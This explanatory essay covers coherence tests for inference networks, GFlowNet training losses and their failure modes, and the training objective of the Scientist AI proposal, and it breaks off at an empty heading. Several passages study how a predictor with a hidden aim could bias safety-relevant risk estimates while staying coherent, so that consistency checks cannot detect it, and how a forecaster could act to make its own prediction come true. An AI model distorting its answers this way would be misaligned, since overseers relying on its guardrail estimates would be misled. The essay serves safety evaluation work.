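# Training an inference network for self-consistency, and what coherence tests can still show afterwards

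## What does a coherence test check, and why would passing it count as evidence?

An inference network is a neural network that takes a query, made up of a context x and a candidate answer y, and estimates the probability of y given x in a single pass. Its uses include forecasting, diagnosis and deciding whether a proposed action is too risky. Checking its answers one at a time is hard, because nobody knows the true probability of most statements worth asking about, and a forecast event may be years away. Checking whether several answers fit together is much easier, because the laws of probability relate the probability of a statement to that of its negation, and the probability of a cause given its effect to that of the effect given its cause. A set of answers is coherent when a single joint distribution could have produced all of them. A coherence test checks, after training, whether the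 answers to related queries obey one of the laws of probability.

How much evidence a passed coherence test provides depends on what else could have produced the pass. Some people take a pass as a sign that a predictor is sound, or even that it has no hidden aims.

### Why separately computed answers can disagree

In principle, we could answer any query without a network by using the joint distribution, which gives a probability to every complete combination of facts. To find the probability of y given x, we add up the probabilities of the combinations in which x and y both hold, then divide by the total probability of those in which x holds. With many variables, there are too many combinations for this to be practical. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

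*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses wet grass to illustrate the problem. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet, given rain, is fairly simple. Estimating how likely rain is, given wet grass, is harder because it means weighing rain against snow, sleet and every other kind of weather, and also against things the question leaves out, such as whether someone turned the sprinklers on. Summing over these unstated variables is called marginalization. Sampling methods can approximate the sum, but they start afresh for every query and can be very slow. An inference network moves the computation into training, which is done once, and each query afterwards takes one pass through the network. This is why the approach is called amortized inference.

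However, the answers no longer come from one table. The network computes each answer in a separate pass, with its own approximation error, and nothing in an ordinary network forces these errors to match. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define their inference network as a function that assigns each query a number between 0 and 1. This definition allows contradictory numbers, and they expect that in practice the network "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution".

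A small example shows what a contradiction looks like. Let the probability of rain be 0.3, the probability of wet grass given rain 0.9, and the probability of wet grass given no rain 0.2. The law of total probability then fixes the probability of wet grass:

P(wet) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Bayes' rule fixes the probability of rain given wet grass:

P(rain given wet) = (0.3 × 0.9) / 0.41 = 0.66

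Now suppose a network gets everything right except the last answer, where it outputs 0.75. That number is plausible by itself, but it conflicts with the other answers. The product rule now gives two different values for the probability of rain and wet grass together, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.41 × 0.75 ≈ 0.31. No joint distribution can have both values, so at least one of the network's answers must be wrong. The tester can work this out without any weather records, but can't tell which answer is wrong.

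### The common checks

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten rules of this kind. The table shows five of them, with the correct values from the rain example. Q stands for the network's answer.

| Check | Rule | Rain example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Q(A) + Q(not A) = 1 | 0.41 for wet, 0.59 for not wet |
| Paraphrase | Q(A) = Q(A′), where A′ restates A | 0.3 for "it rained" and for "rain fell" |
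| Conjunction | max(Q(A) + Q(B) − 1, 0) ≤ Q(A and B) ≤ min(Q(A), Q(B)) | 0.27 for rain and wet, between 0 and 0.3 |
| Conditional | Q(A) × Q(B given A) = Q(A and B) | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Expected evidence | Q(A) = Q(A given B) × Q(B) + Q(A given not B) × (1 − Q(B)) | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41 |

The classical argument for such rules, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, is about betting. Treat each stated probability as a price at which its owner will buy or sell a ticket worth 1 if the statement is true. If the prices are coherent, no opponent can arrange bets that are certain to lose the owner money. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The forecaster will pay 1.30 for the two tickets, but exactly one of them pays out, so the forecaster loses 0.30 whatever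 happens. The faulty rain answer also guarantees a loss. An opponent sells the network's owner a bet on rain at 0.75, with a refund if the grass is dry. The opponent then buys back the same payoffs at the network's own prices, as a ticket for rain and wet grass together at 0.27 and three quarters of a ticket for dry grass at 0.59 a ticket. The owner receives 0.71 for these and so loses about 0.04 whatever the weather.

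*Are language models rational?* (2024) objects to applying the coherence norm to language models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's degree of belief, and because a model that faithfully captures incoherent training data should itself be incoherent. The first objection mostly does not apply to an inference network, which is designed to output a probability. The second is weaker when the training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is coherent by definition, than when it is human text.

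A practical test also needs a tolerance, because systems can give slightly different answers to the same question. Paleka and colleagues score a violation by the profit an opponent could guarantee. They count a check as failed if the score is 0.01 or higher, which is roughly the score for assigning probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to a statement and its negation. Li and colleagues repeated every question to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what variation between repeated answers alone would cause.

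*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides a recent baseline for general-purpose language models. Potash tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, asking each question in a separate call so that the model couldn't see its other answers. Each item contained short records, such as the past reports of several news sources, and a hidden fact to infer from them, such as whether one source was careful. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. In log-odds, the scale Potash mainly uses, Claude Haiku 5.5's gap was more than four times GPT-6.1 Sol's. Potash also asked some items in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average violation, but most of GLM's came from random variation, which averaging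 would reduce, while Gemini's contradictions largely persisted across wordings.

### Three things a pass might show

On the most modest interpretation, a network that passes is competent at inference, meaning that it combines evidence roughly as the laws of probability require instead of answering each question from surface cues in its wording. Even this conclusion requires a well-chosen set of checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. Such a forecaster also satisfies the conjunction bounds. Of the five checks in the table, it fails only the conditional one, which requires the product of two answers (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) to equal a third (0.5). *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) combines separately asked judgments into expressions that should all equal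 zero, and constant answers don't make all of them zero either. A network that passes a varied set of checks, including conditional questions, has probably learned something about how its answers are related.

A coherence failure proves that some answer is inaccurate, because answers that all matched the correct posterior would be coherent. A pass doesn't prove that the answers are accurate, because wrong answers can also be consistent with each other. Suppose the network puts the probability of rain at 0.9, when the correct figure is 0.3, and works out its other answers from there. It will answer 0.83 for wet grass and 0.98 for rain given wet grass, and pass every check in the table. Potash states the general rule that the gap between a direct answer and the figure implied by the other answers can be no larger than the sum of the errors in the two. A wide gap therefore means that at least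 one of them has a large error, but two large errors that agree leave no gap. Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often things happen over many cases, so a system can be well calibrated overall while contradicting itself within a single case.

The strongest claim that passing could be taken to support is that the network has no hidden aim, meaning no tendency to distort some of its answers toward an outcome in the world. A coherence test can catch such distortion only when the network fails to adjust related answers to match. If the network lowers its probability of rain given wet grass from 0.66 to 0.40 and changes nothing else, its answers violate the product rule. If it instead lowers the probability of rain itself from 0.3 to 0.13 and adjusts the related answers consistently, the probability of rain given wet grass still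 falls to 0.40, but every check passes.

Accuracy would not be enough evidence either, because a predictor can act to make its own forecast come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. His forecast is accurate, and it could also be perfectly coherent.

### When a pass is evidence

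The Bayes factor measures how strongly a test result favours one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. Suppose 90% of competent networks would pass a certain set of checks, and 30% of networks that rely on surface cues would. A pass then has a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of competence, and moves even odds to three to one. A failure has a factor of one seventh (0.1 divided by 0.7), so with these numbers a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

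If both kinds of network would pass equally often, the factor is 1 and the result is no evidence for one over the other. For example, the network that has moved the probability of rain to 0.13 and adjusted everything else is as sure to pass as an honest one, so a pass doesn't change the odds between them. The same pass may still be strong evidence against the hypothesis that the network answers from surface cues, because the strength of the evidence depends on which two hypotheses are being compared.

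Passing an easy check is weak evidence for a related reason. Potash found that each model's probabilities for the possible states of a hidden variable almost always added up to 1. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that, in English, three of five models never violated the conjunction rule and the highest violation rate was 10%. When nearly all systems pass, good and bad alike, a pass does little to favour any hypothesis. Setting the tolerance too wide causes the same problem. Current systems differ far more on checks that require them to reason through an unstated cause, so passing those checks can be stronger evidence.

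Such evidence would matter for the Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as an AI that explains and predicts without having goals. A world model generates theories to explain the observed data, and an inference network, called the Predictor in the 2026 paper, estimates the probability of a statement in a given context. The target is a Bayesian posterior, so each query has one correct answer, which the trained network can only approximate. The designers want the Predictor to act as a guardrail that blocks an output if it would raise the estimated risk of harm too far. A Predictor that biased those estimates downward would defeat the purpose, and nobody has the correct values to check them against. The 2026 paper suggests testing any concrete implementation with paraphrases, contradictions and entailments to check that the network interprets statements as intended. It also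 acknowledges that an optimizer hidden in the network's weights might produce generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. It argues that this would require a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare among possible Predictors and penalized by the training loss.

The same proposal creates a problem for coherence tests. Bengio and colleagues describe its training as driven by the removal of inconsistencies, and the 2025 plan draws on GFlowNets, generative networks whose losses penalize disagreement among the network's own outputs. If the loss has already penalized the network whenever its probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't sum to 1, a negation test repeats the training exercise. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency metric could "Goodhart" it, improving the score without improving what the score was supposed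 to measure. When a test checks a rule that was also in the training loss, the network may be almost certain to pass whichever of the tester's hypotheses is true.

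## How do GFlowNet losses train a network to agree with itself?

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object, such as a molecule made of chemical fragments or a sequence of letters, one step at a time. Its designer assigns every finished object a positive number, called its reward, and trains the network to produce each object with probability proportional to that reward. An object with reward 6 should come up three times as often as one with reward 2, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would try to produce only the best one. This is useful in fields like drug discovery, where researchers want many different good candidates. A GFlowNet can also perform Bayesian inference if the reward for each hypothesis is its prior probability times the likelihood of the data, because the target distribution is then the posterior.

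To turn an object's reward into a probability, we have to divide it by the total reward of all possible objects, and there are usually too many objects to compute that total. GFlowNet training avoids this sum. The network has several outputs that would satisfy certain equations if its distribution were right, and the loss grows the further they are from satisfying them. An example with four objects shows why this works and how it can fail.

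### Flows and policies

Suppose the network writes two bits, one after the other, and the rewards are 1 for 00, 3 for 01, 2 for 10 and 2 for 11. The total is 8, so the correct probabilities are 1/8, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/4.

Each partly or fully built object is a state. Here the states are the empty start, the unfinished sequences 0 and 1, and the four finished sequences. A trajectory is a complete path from the start to a finished object. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compares building objects to water running through pipes. The total flow, Z, enters at the start and divides at each state, and the amount that reaches each finished object should equal its reward. The state flow F(s) is the amount that passes through state s. The forward policy P_F(s′ given s) is the share of the flow at s that continues to s′, which is also the probability that the network steps from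 s to s′ when building an object. The backward policy P_B(s given s′) is the share of the flow into s′ that came from s.

We can find the correct flows by working back from the rewards. State 0 leads to 00 and 01, so its flow is 1 + 3 = 4. State 1 leads to 10 and 11, so its flow is 2 + 2 = 4, and Z is 4 + 4 = 8. The network should therefore start with 0 or 1 equally often. After a 0 it should write 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, and after a 1 it should write either digit with probability 1/2. The backward policy always assigns probability 1 in this example, because only one path leads to each state.

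### Three balance conditions

GFlowNets use three main conditions that describe the same correct flow but compare different outputs. R(x) is the reward of the finished object x.

| Condition | Equation | Outputs that have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | Flow into s = flow out of s | The flows assigned to the steps into and out of one state |
| Detailed balance | F(s) × P_F(s′ given s) = F(s′) × P_B(s given s′) | The state flows at both ends of one step, and the two policies for that step |
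| Trajectory balance | Z × (product of P_F along the path) = R(x) × (product of P_B along the path) | The total flow and both policies along a whole path |

The trajectory balance loss contains the reward directly. In flow matching and detailed balance, the reward enters at the last step, where it replaces the flow at the finished object.

Detailed balance is a form of the product rule. Dividing both sides by Z turns each state flow into the probability of passing through that state. Each side then gives the probability of the same step, one calculated forwards and the other backwards. The rain example had the same structure, with 0.3 × 0.9 on one side and 0.41 × 0.66 on the other.

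Each condition becomes a loss in the same way: take the logarithm of the left side divided by the right side, and square it. For trajectory balance this gives

loss = (log [Z × product of P_F / (R(x) × product of P_B)])²

The loss is zero when the two sides are equal. Suppose a two-bit network has the correct Z of 8 but chooses each bit by a fair coin flip. Z times the path probability is then 8 × 1/4 = 2 for every sequence. This equals the reward for 10 and 11, so their losses are 0. It is twice the reward for 00, which gives a loss of 0.48, and two thirds of the reward for 01, which gives a loss of 0.16. Because the loss uses a logarithm, an error of a factor of two gives a loss of 0.48 whether the reward is 1 or a million.

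More of the network's outputs must agree when several paths lead to the same object. Suppose the network can now fill in the two bits in either order, so that it can reach 01 by writing either bit first, and the backward policy is fixed so that each path carries half the reward. The flow through "first bit 0, second bit open" is then half of 1 plus half of 3, or 2. The flow through "first bit open, second bit 1" is half of 3 plus half of 2, or 2.5. The network reaches 01 along the first path with probability 2/8 × 1.5/2 and along the second with probability 2.5/8 × 1.5/2.5. Both equal 1.5/8, and they add up to the correct 3/8. The two calculations use different network outputs, and they match only because the loss compares both with the same reward.

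Whitammer and colleagues introduced trajectory balance to speed up learning on long sequences. Under the two older conditions, information about the reward travels back from the finished object one step at a time, while a trajectory-balance update compares the whole path with the reward at once. Each training step samples a path from the network's forward policy or a more random version of it, computes the loss on that path, and adjusts the network's outputs to reduce the loss.

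### Why zero loss everywhere is enough

Summing the trajectory-balance equation over all the paths that end at a finished object x turns the left side into Z times the probability that the network produces x. On the right side, the backward probabilities of these paths sum to 1, which leaves R(x). The probability of x is therefore R(x)/Z. Since the probabilities of all objects sum to 1, the learned Z must equal the total reward, which could not be computed directly.

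Detailed balance gives the same result. If we multiply its equations along a path, every intermediate state flow appears once on each side and cancels, leaving trajectory balance. Flow matching also leads to trajectory balance, because we can compute the forward and backward policies from the flow on each step.

The proof requires the equation to hold on every complete path, but training measures the loss only on sampled paths. Whitammer and colleagues therefore require the policy that generates the training paths to give every path a positive probability.

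### A consistent network that misses half the objects

Suppose training has produced a network that writes two-bit strings, always starts with 0, and has Z = 4. After the 0, it writes the second bit with the correct probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4.

| Sequence | Reward | Correct probability | Network's probability | Network's Z × P_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 01 | 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3 |
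| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

On both paths the network takes, the last column equals the reward, so the loss is zero. A tester could draw a million sequences from the network, check trajectory balance on each, and find no violation. The sequences would also appear in the right ratio of one to three. These samples wouldn't reveal the error in Z either, because 4 is the correct total for the objects the network produces. But the network never produces half of the sequences it should. Checking trajectory balance on the sequence 10 would reveal this, because the network's side of the equation is 0 and the reward is 2.

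A real network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability hardly helps. If only one in a million of the network's samples starts with 1, the loss on those paths is about 191, but the average over all its samples is about 0.0002.

Ordinary coherence checks would not find the problem. Multiplying out any forward policy gives a valid joint distribution, so the network's probabilities for "the first bit is 0" and "the first bit is 1" still sum to 1. If the network also outputs state flows, they must conflict somewhere on the missing branch, but a test will find the conflict only if it checks that branch. The flow at state 1 either matches the small flow arriving from the start and is too small for the rewards that follow, or matches the rewards and is too large for what arrives.

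### The reward is the only outside anchor

An outside anchor is a quantity in the loss that the network cannot change. In a GFlowNet, only the reward ties the network's outputs to the intended distribution, because everything else in the equations is either an output of the network or a backward policy that the designer may choose freely. Balance between the start and the unfinished states is possible for any positive reward.

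For instance, suppose someone raises the reward of 11 from 2 to 10 before training. The correct flows for the altered reward are 4 at state 0, 12 at state 1 and 16 in total. The trained network chooses 1 first with probability 3/4 and produces 11 with probability 5/8 instead of 1/4. All its balance equations hold exactly on every path, so nobody could tell from the agreement among its outputs that the reward had changed. We would have to compare the flow of 10 into 11 with the original reward of 2.

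Something similar has happened by accident. Two GFlowNet variants, forward-looking and LED, split the reward into contributions from each step so that the network gets feedback before the object is finished. For this to work, the flow at each finished object must still equal the reward. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) proved that without this constraint, a network with zero loss everywhere samples in proportion to the reward times a leftover factor that the network itself supplies. Many different distributions therefore give zero loss. They also report strong reasons to believe that some experiments in the original papers on these variants omitted the constraint.

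### From a small loss to a correct distribution

Real training never reaches zero loss everywhere, so researchers have tried to work out how wrong a distribution can be when the loss is small. One common measure of error is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 0.5 for the network that always starts with 0.

A small loss on every path limits how far the learned distribution can be from the target. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, proved that when the trajectory-balance loss is at most c² on every path, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 1 − exp(−2c). If no path is off by more than about 5% (c = 0.05), this distance is below 0.1. Errors in the other two losses can accumulate over a path, so the bound becomes 1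 − exp(−2Lc), where L is the length of the longest path. With 20 steps and the same c, the bound is 0.86, close to the maximum possible distance of 1.

Nobody can check every path in a large problem, so Lei and colleagues also derived a certificate that uses two sets of sampled paths, one from the network and one from the target distribution. If a thousand paths of each kind all stay within c = 0.05, the total variation is below about 0.11 with 95% confidence. The network that always starts with 0 would fail almost at once, because half of the target samples start with 1. But target samples are what a GFlowNet is supposed to provide. On problems where nobody can draw them, Lei and colleagues use a stored list of the highest-reward objects found so far, and the certificate then covers only those objects, not regions that training never found.

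Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, published in October, replaced the limit on every path with the average loss, which is what training actually reduces. They measure error by the symmetric KL divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Their bound is

error ≤ C × √(2 × K × average loss)

For trajectory balance, C is at most 2, and the average loss includes a factor of one half. K describes how well training covers the paths on which the network is wrong. The network's error on a path is the difference between how often it takes that path and how often it should, and these errors are rescaled to sum to 1. K is the largest ratio of a path's rescaled error to the probability that training samples that path. If the network is wrong on a path that training never samples, K is infinite and the bound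 is uninformative.

If the two-bit network that starts with 1 one time in a million trains only on its own samples, its average loss is about 0.0001, but K is 500,000. The bound is therefore about 10, and the actual error is 6.9. If instead one training sequence in a hundred is chosen uniformly at random, K falls to 100 and the same network's average loss rises to about 0.5. The error now shows up in the loss, so training can correct it.

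Hu and colleagues also show that, with good coverage and some conditions on how smoothly the loss behaves, the average loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of training steps until it reaches a floor set by what the network can represent. They say these conditions still need checking in practice, especially for neural networks. Da Silva and colleagues give a case in which the floor is high. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a kind of neural network that cannot distinguish between certain steps that lead to different graphs. When two such graphs had rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, the network produced them equally often throughout training.

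A large loss doesn't always mean a large error either. Lei and colleagues consider a tree of choices in which all finished objects should be equally likely, but the network almost never produces one of them. With three choices at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 objects, and missing one gives a total variation of less than 0.00002. But if the network gives that object a millionth of its proper share, the loss on its path is 191. Such spikes can destabilize training even when the distribution is almost right.

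Da Silva and colleagues show that an imbalance near the start can do more damage than one near the end, because more objects lie downstream of it. To stop any one step from dominating the detailed-balance loss, they also tried weighting each step by one divided by the number of finished objects downstream of it, so early steps count for less. This sped up learning on two of their four tasks and made little difference on the other two, including a grid task. But when Lei and colleagues tried this weighting on larger four-dimensional grids, it did worse than any other method they tested.

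### Finding the paths that training has missed

Since the loss only provides information about the paths sampled in training, much of the research on GFlowNets is about which paths to sample. The simplest choice is to train on the network's own output, which tends to preserve whatever the network already does. Fawkes and Hartford (2026) explain why in *f-Trajectory Balance*. On the network's own samples, the trajectory-balance loss pushes the forward policy in the same direction as the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalizes producing objects that are rare under the target distribution but only lightly penalizes leaving out common ones. So networks trained this way tend to settle on a few high-reward regions, or modes.

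Fawkes and Hartford designed alternative losses that penalize a network more for missing parts of the target distribution. On a two-dimensional grid with a high-reward region in each corner, the network found all four corners with two of these losses and fitted the distribution faster than with standard trajectory balance. With a loss chosen for the opposite tendency, it got stuck on the first corner it found. Fawkes and Hartford also tuned an image generator to draw only even handwritten digits. It should have drawn each even digit equally often, but with standard trajectory balance it drew too many 0s and 6s. All these losses reach their minimum at the right distribution, provided the training samples cover everything the target can produce.

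Lei and colleagues' tests include a large-scale version of the two-bit failure. Their hardest grid has four dimensions with 32 positions in each, and 16 separate high-reward regions. After training with trajectory balance or flow matching, the total variation was 0.94, the same to three decimal places in all five runs. A network that sampled only one of the 16 regions, but sampled it correctly, would score 15/16, or about 0.94. Detailed balance gave 0.34 on the same grid. These figures were estimated from 100,000 samples spread over about 65,000 high-reward positions, so even a perfect sampler would have scored roughly 0.3. The detailed-balance network was therefore close to correct.

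The training loss was a poor guide to this. The biggest spikes occurred on a smaller grid, with 16 positions in each dimension. The larger grid produced fewer spikes because the trajectory-balance and flow-matching networks rarely sampled paths from more than one region, so their losses rarely measured their errors elsewhere.

The usual remedy is to take some steps at random. This works for two bits, but random steps have only about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of producing a particular 64-bit sequence. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a network has nearly collapsed onto some of the modes, random steps and the network's own steps can both have a negligible chance of reaching the others.

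Another method, Adaptive Teacher, trains a second GFlowNet to find valuable objects that the first one gets wrong. The second network's reward combines the first network's loss with the original reward. Lei and colleagues compared this method with others on 14-letter RNA sequences, where 8,967 of the 268 million possible sequences have high rewards. During training, Adaptive Teacher found about 5,400 of the high-reward sequences, and trajectory balance found 3,200. But in 100,000 samples from each finished network, Adaptive Teacher produced 605 of them and trajectory balance 592, a difference well within the variation between runs. Finding an object in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished network will produce it. These figures don't prove that the network lost what the search had found, because even a perfect sampler would have missed some sequences in 100,000 draws. Lei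 and colleagues' own method, which limits the size of the loss spikes, found fewer sequences than Adaptive Teacher in training (about 3,500) but produced more afterwards (704).

Dall'Antonia and colleagues object that searching for high loss can waste samples on regions the first network already handles well. In their method, ACE, the second network must avoid every object that the first produces often enough, and sample the rest in proportion to reward. In the two-bit example, the second network would produce only 10 and 11, and its Z would be 4. ACE divides the training samples between the networks according to their Z values, so half the samples would now come from the missing branch. In a search for antimicrobial peptides among about 10 trillion sequences of up to ten amino acids, ACE found roughly ten times as many promising candidates as the competing methods. ACE makes it less likely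 that training misses a region entirely, but it can still happen, because the second network has to find a region before it can learn to sample it.

A consistency check can also test sequences other than the samples it starts from. *Delta-AI* (Falet, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a network by changing one variable of a sample at a time. The ratio of the network's probabilities before and after the change must match the ratio given by known factors of the target distribution. Z cancels in this ratio, so its value isn't needed. In the two-bit example, changing 00 to 10 should double the probability. The network that always starts with 0 fails this check, even though it does produce 00. But each check only covers sequences one change away from a sample, so a region several changes away could still go untested.

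The last possibility is that the network gets unvisited paths right without training on them. All its outputs come from the same parameters, so what it learns on some paths can affect its answers on others. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Bengio, 2024) tested this and found that the functions GFlowNets learn have structure that helps them generalize. It also found that the networks are sensitive to training on paths their own policy did not generate, although the reward they implicitly learn is robust to such changes. These results are encouraging, but generalization depends on the network and the task, because the loss does not constrain the outputs for every path. If training includes only the sequences 00 and 01, the loss is the same whatever the network outputs for 10 and 11.

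### Measuring correctness separately from the loss

Several popular measures of a GFlowNet's performance cannot detect these failures. Researchers often count the high-reward objects found during training, or average the rewards of the best ones. Another measure, accuracy, is the average reward of the network's samples divided by the average reward under the correct distribution, capped at 100%. The two-bit network that always starts with 0 has an average reward of 2.5, compared with 2.25 under the correct distribution, so its accuracy is 100%.

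da Silva and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They tested the forward-looking and LED variants without the constraint that ties the final flows to the reward. These networks scored 100% for accuracy on every task, even though they sampled from the wrong distribution. An ordinary trajectory-balance network, which sampled far more correctly, scored 94% on building sets, 81% on building multisets and 97% on designing DNA sequences. The faulty variants also found more high-reward objects during training.

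As an alternative, da Silva and colleagues propose a measure called flow consistency in subgraphs, or FCS. It takes small groups of finished objects and computes the total variation distance between the network's probabilities and the rewards, each normalized within the group, then averages this distance over many groups. The total reward over all objects cancels within each group, so FCS can be computed without knowing it. If every group of a given size has some chance of selection, the average is zero only when the network samples exactly in proportion to reward. In tests where they could also compute the true error, FCS had a rank correlation with it of 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and was up to a thousand times faster to compute.

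FCS also depends on which objects go into the groups. For the network that always starts with 0, the pair 00 and 01 shows no error, but the pair 00 and 10 shows a large one, because the network gives 00 all of the pair's probability when it should have only a third. A tester who forms groups only from the network's own samples will never compare 00 with 10, so the groups have to come from a source that includes objects the network may have left out. Da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025) later derived statistical guarantees for FCS when a network learns from a limited set of paths, in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, but these also rest on assumptions about how the paths are sampled.

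The most direct test uses a problem with a known answer. On small grids, trees and sets, researchers can list every object, add up the rewards and compute the exact probability that the network should give to each. Lei and colleagues used this method to find that their networks had missed 15 of the 16 regions. Where only one path leads to each object, or the number of paths is small, researchers can also compute the network's own probabilities exactly, which avoids the noise of counting samples. On the RNA task, the error estimated from 100,000 samples stopped improving during training, while Lei and colleagues' bounds, calculated from 1,000 samples, continued to fall. A known-answer test can expose a faulty loss or a poor exploration method before anyone relies on it. But a method that finds all 16 regions of a grid may still miss some in a problem too large to list, where the tester has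 to decide which unvisited objects to check without knowing where they are.

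## What consistency terms does the Scientist AI proposal put into training?

A GFlowNet designer supplies a reward, and training makes the network's outputs agree with it. For a question such as whether a drug is safe, nobody can write down a reward for each possible answer. The Scientist AI would therefore take its training target from observed data and a prior. Two papers describe how. The 2025 paper contains no equations, and the July 2026 paper defines what the training loss must achieve but gives no formula for computing it. We have to infer the proposal's consistency terms from these descriptions and the earlier mathematics they build on.

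### The 2025 design

The first component, the world model, generates theories, which are sets of statements about what causes what, in ordinary or formal language. It should generate them in proportion to their posterior probability, and Bengio and colleagues name GFlowNet objectives as one way to train it. The prior favours short theories. A theory that takes 10 more bits to write down than another reaches the same posterior probability only if it makes the data 1,024 times as likely.

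The second component, the inference machine, answers queries. Ideally it would average the predictions of all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, but there are too many theories to list. Instead, it trains on synthetic examples generated by the world model, and optionally on real data. Bengio and colleagues argue that this needs much less real data, because it is usually easier to describe how something works than to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules. On this view, real data only have to identify the right theories, and the number of training examples then depends on computing power.

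Bengio and colleagues claim that when a GFlowNet-type loss is zero, the network outputs exactly the desired conditional probability, and that each query has only one such answer. They consider this uniqueness important for safety, because a network with several equally good answers could choose between them based on their effects on the world. They note that uniqueness fails when the premises of a question contradict each other, because the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero and any answer satisfies the objective. They would avoid such questions.

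They also acknowledge that finite computing power will leave the loss above zero, and that the world model can miss good theories, just as a GFlowNet can miss high-reward regions. As a partial remedy, they would give the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. Training may also find roughly the right theory but get its details wrong, which can leave small inconsistencies between its parts. They suggest estimating the network's error and blocking actions more readily when the error could be large. When they wrote, researchers had tried these inference methods only on short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

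The likelihood of the data under a theory is often impossible to compute exactly, because the theory and the data leave out relevant facts. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that the inference machine could estimate it. This affects whether the likelihood counts as an outside anchor, because it creates a loop. The world model's theories produce the examples that train the inference machine, and the inference machine's estimates then help determine which theories the world model makes more probable. If the inference machine underestimates how well a theory fits the data, the world model will generate that theory less often and produce fewer examples that could correct the mistake. Bengio and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement, because it favours theories that are practical to calculate with. Chemists, for example, use chemical rules for large molecules because the equations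 of quantum physics take too much computation to solve.

### An objective defined by its minimum

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning each source into a true record, because much of what people write is false. In the paper's example, the Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. Measurements, proofs and program outputs would enter the dataset as facts, and almost everything else as a record that a particular source made a claim. This dataset and a fixed prior determine the posterior, P_n, which gives the correct answer to each query.

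Bengio and colleagues then require a training objective, J, that measures how far the Predictor, Q, is from this posterior:

J(Q) = 0 if Q(y given x) = P_n(y given x) for every query, and J(Q) > 0 otherwise

A loss made up only of coherence checks can't meet this requirement. The network in the first section that put the probability of rain at 0.9 instead of 0.3, and derived its other answers from that, would have a coherence loss of zero. J has to be positive for that network, so it must also depend on the data and the prior, though the requirement doesn't determine how. The average squared difference between Q and P_n would meet the requirement, for example, but nobody can compute P_n for most questions.

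The rest of the 2026 paper narrows the choice a little. J should be a weighted average of losses on individual queries, and a minimum share of the weight should go to the questions about harm that the guardrail will ask. Bengio and colleagues also suggest splitting the objective in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; data) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first term fits the Predictor's explanations of the past to the data. The second makes its predictions about the future follow from those explanations. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the answers inside it as fixed numbers. Without it, training could reduce the second term by changing the explanations to suit the predictions. Bengio and colleagues include the stop-gradient because they don't want any training signal to favour an explanation for its effects on the future. They have not yet analysed whether the split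 is enough to satisfy their formal condition.

On LawZero's page for the paper, Bengio and colleagues describe training as "aimed solely" at removing "indefensible epistemic inconsistencies". But neither the page nor the paper lists these inconsistencies or gives a formula for penalizing them. The paper sets requirements for a future system, but contains no finished loss, no completed algorithm for turning sources into records, and no experiment with a trained Predictor. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with much still to do.

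### The Explainer

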